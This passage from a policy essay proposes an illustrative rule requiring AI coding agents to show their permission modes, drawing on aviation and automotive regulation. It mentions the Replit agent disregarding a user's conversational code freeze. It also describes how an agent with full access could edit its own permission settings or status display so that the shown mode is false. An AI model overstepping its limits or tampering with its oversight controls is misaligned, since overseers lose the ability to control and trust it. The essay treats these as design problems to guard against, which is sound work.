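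The paper also says that a system controlled by speech should acknowledge what the user intends, and that the user should be able to spot a wrong interpretation easily. A restricted vocabulary with fixed grammar, like the one pilots use on the radio, would reduce errors but allow less flexibility. EASA also warns that detailed explanations take effort to absorb and can slow people down in a critical situation.

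In June 2026 EASA (2026) issued a draft of the paper's next edition, which also covers systems whose user is remote or absent. A person outside the cockpit can't see a mode display inside it. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities that September, EASA (2026) wrote that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", and suggested asking whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations.

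### Illustration: a four-clause rule for coding agents

The draft below is an invented example that adapts the airliner rule, 25.1329(i), and UN Regulation 157 on automated driving. No regulator has proposed it.

1. *Current mode.* While an agent can act, its interface must continuously show the active permission mode and any armed mode. It must also show any exception that lets the agent do more than the active mode normally allows. The indication must come from the component that enforces the mode. Neither the user's selection nor the agent's own description of its mode is enough.

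2. *Changes.* The interface must signal every change of mode that the user did not command, and every refusal of a mode the user requested, and give the reason. A change that lets the agent do more without asking must require a deliberate action by the user that has no other effect.

3. *Record.* The program must record the time and cause of every mode change, in a place the agent cannot alter. When the user returns, the interface must show the changes since the user's last input.

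4. *Understanding.* The provider must design the modes' names, controls and indications to minimize confusion about what the agent can do without asking. It must test the design with representative users and publish the results.

The ban on relying on the user's selection and the duty to minimize confusion come from the FAA's rule. The constant signal, the notice of a refusal and the log come from Regulation 157. Neither rule includes a test of users' understanding, so the test follows the FDA's approach to insulin pumps.

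The first clause would require Codex to keep its permission mode visible in the terminal, where users currently have to ask for a summary to see it. Claude Code already shows the mode there, but it would also have to show any exceptions to that mode. For example, a user who had pre-approved a command for running scripts might see "manual mode on, scripts allowed". The label for plan mode would also have to indicate when the program does not block edits.

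The second clause would require more changes. Anthropic would have to split Claude Code's option "Yes, and switch to auto mode" into two answers. Approving a blocked action could no longer also resume auto mode. Pressing Shift+Tab to move from plan to auto mode is harder to judge, because the key press has no other effect, but users can easily press it once too often. A regulator could accept a double press as a safeguard, as Regulation 157 does.

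The third clause would require more than a list of the actions that an AI reviewer approved or blocked. A developer who comes back after lunch also needs to know, for example, that an administrator disabled auto mode at 12:40 or that the agent has been waiting for an answer since then.

The fourth clause would probably cause trouble for the name "don't ask", one of Claude Code's stricter modes. Software providers can test such names much more cheaply than carmakers can, by running the hidden-label test described earlier in a small share of real sessions. If 150 of 3,000 users answered wrongly, the estimated error rate would be about 5 per cent, give or take 0.8 percentage points. The users who agreed to answer might be more attentive than the rest, so the true rate could be higher.

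The same six questions show how far the draft goes beyond existing law:

| Question | AI Act, Article 14 | Machinery Regulation, section 1.2.5 | Illustrative rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Which states count as modes? | No list; it depends on what the overseer needs to know | Modes that need different safety measures or procedures | Active and armed permission modes, with exceptions |
| 2. Must the indication be continuous? | Not expressly | In effect for a selector, whose position stays visible; less clear for a substitute | Yes, while the agent can act |
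| 3. Must it report the actual state? | In effect, because the overseer must be able to monitor operation | The selected mode must override the others, so the two should match | Yes, from the component that enforces the mode |
| 4. Must the system signal its own changes? | Only where the overseer needs this to monitor the system | No | Yes, with the reason |
| 5. How distinct must modes look? | No names or symbols fixed | Each position clearly identifiable | Names must minimize confusion; none fixed |
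| 6. Who tests understanding? | Usually the provider, with no pass mark | The section requires no test | The provider, which publishes the results |

### Where the rule strains

An airliner has two pilots for one flight guidance system, but one developer may run ten agents. If each agent changed mode four times an hour without a command, the second clause would produce a signal every 90 seconds on average, and the developer would soon ignore them all. A workable version would interrupt the user only when an agent gained freedom or stopped to wait, and would show other changes silently. It would also need something like the Machinery Regulation's clause on remote controls, so that a user tightening an agent's permissions could see which agent they were changing.

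A single mode label can be inaccurate when an agent uses sub-agents, because the main agent may be in plan mode while a sub-agent can edit files. Degani, Kirlik and Shafto observed that the full status of a complex machine is a list with one entry for each subsystem. The safest short label would show the widest permission that any agent in the session has, such as "plan mode, one sub-agent can edit", with a full list of each agent's mode a keypress away. A product can avoid the problem by never giving a sub-agent wider permissions than the main agent has.

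A continuous display achieves nothing when nobody is watching. Regulation 157 requires the system to check that the driver is available and to stop the car if the driver does not respond. The Machinery Regulation does not let an autonomous mobile machine run without its supervisory function. Applying either rule to coding agents would end overnight work, which is one of the main reasons people use them. For unattended sessions, a better rule might limit what the agent can do, for instance by barring permanent deletion, and also require the record in the third clause. The draft European standard appears to cover such cases, since it has headings for retrospective review and for cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible.

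Limits in ordinary language are harder to display. If a user types "don't touch the live database", there may be no component that enforces the limit, and under the first clause the interface could not then show it as part of the mode. The program could offer to turn the sentence into a stored rule and ask the user to confirm it, much as EASA wants a system to acknowledge a spoken request. But the rule might block one connection to the database and miss a second, and the user would then trust an incomplete restriction. Other instructions, such as "be careful with customer data", are too vague to enforce. The interface should label these as requests to the model, so that users do not mistake them for enforced limits. Such a label would have given Jason Lemkin some warning that his code freeze, which existed only in his conversation with Replit's agent, was not enforced.

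An agent that can alter its own settings can make the mode display unreliable. With full access to the computer, it may be able to edit the file that stores its permissions or the program that draws the status bar. The label could then read "manual" while nothing enforced manual mode. Requiring the indication to come from the enforcing component helps only if the agent cannot change that component. The draft would therefore need a fifth clause, modelled on the Machinery Regulation's ban on hazardous changes to settings, requiring the provider to keep the controls where the agent cannot change them. For agents with nearly unlimited access, this may mean running the agent in a sandbox or on a separate computer.

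### Should it be law?

There has been little public debate about mode displays for AI agents, so most of the named positions come from related debates. In response to EASA's proposal, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, argued that labelling a system "AI" does not justify less control or understanding, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. The same reasoning applies outside aviation. If a train must show its driver who is responsible for the track ahead, it seems odd that software able to erase a company's records need not show whether it will ask for approval first.

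A mandate would also require clear and consistent mode displays, which competition has so far not produced. Users choose an agent mainly for the quality of its work, and may discover that its mode display is poor only after an accident. Each company has reason to improve its own display, but little reason to make "auto" mean the same thing as it does in a rival's product.

The objection about cost has already changed the law. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union justified the Omnibus partly by a heavier compliance burden than expected, and noted that smaller companies find such burdens harder to bear. But they attributed the extra burden to standards and authorities that were not ready on time. A status label needs neither, and Claude Code already has one. The draft's fourth clause would account for most of its cost, because small providers would have to run user tests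 without an agreed method. A regulator could exempt them from that clause at first.

A rule could also fix the wrong design too early. Permission modes change quickly, as Claude Code's recent switch to starting in auto mode shows, and legal specifications such as the European train symbols change slowly. The draft avoids most of this risk by not prescribing names or symbols, but developers must then learn new terms for each product. It still seems worth requiring one common warning now, for any mode in which the agent can do nearly everything without asking. That warning would address the most dangerous confusion, and its meaning is unlikely to become outdated.

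The best-supported objection is that people will ignore the label. Airline pilots miss many mode changes despite their training, and users of coding agents have less training and are often looking at another window. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the broader complaint that the Act assumes human oversight works. The draft only partly addresses this. Its second clause does not depend on anyone noticing a label, because the agent cannot gain freedom until the user acts. For the worst outcomes, such as losing a database that has no backup, an enforced limit is a better safeguard than any display, and a regulator who could have only one should choose the limit.

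Some users would object that the choice of mode is theirs. A developer who runs an unrestricted agent on a disposable computer already knows the mode and would lose little if the agent damaged the machine, so extra signals would only annoy her. A display would still let her choose any mode, though the separate confirmation would briefly delay her each time she switched to a less restrictive one. But many users are not in her position, since agents often work on code and data that belong to employers and customers. EASA holds that the effort put into assurance should match the safety risk. On that principle, the rule could let users switch off the signals in an isolated environment but require them wherever the agent can reach other people's data.
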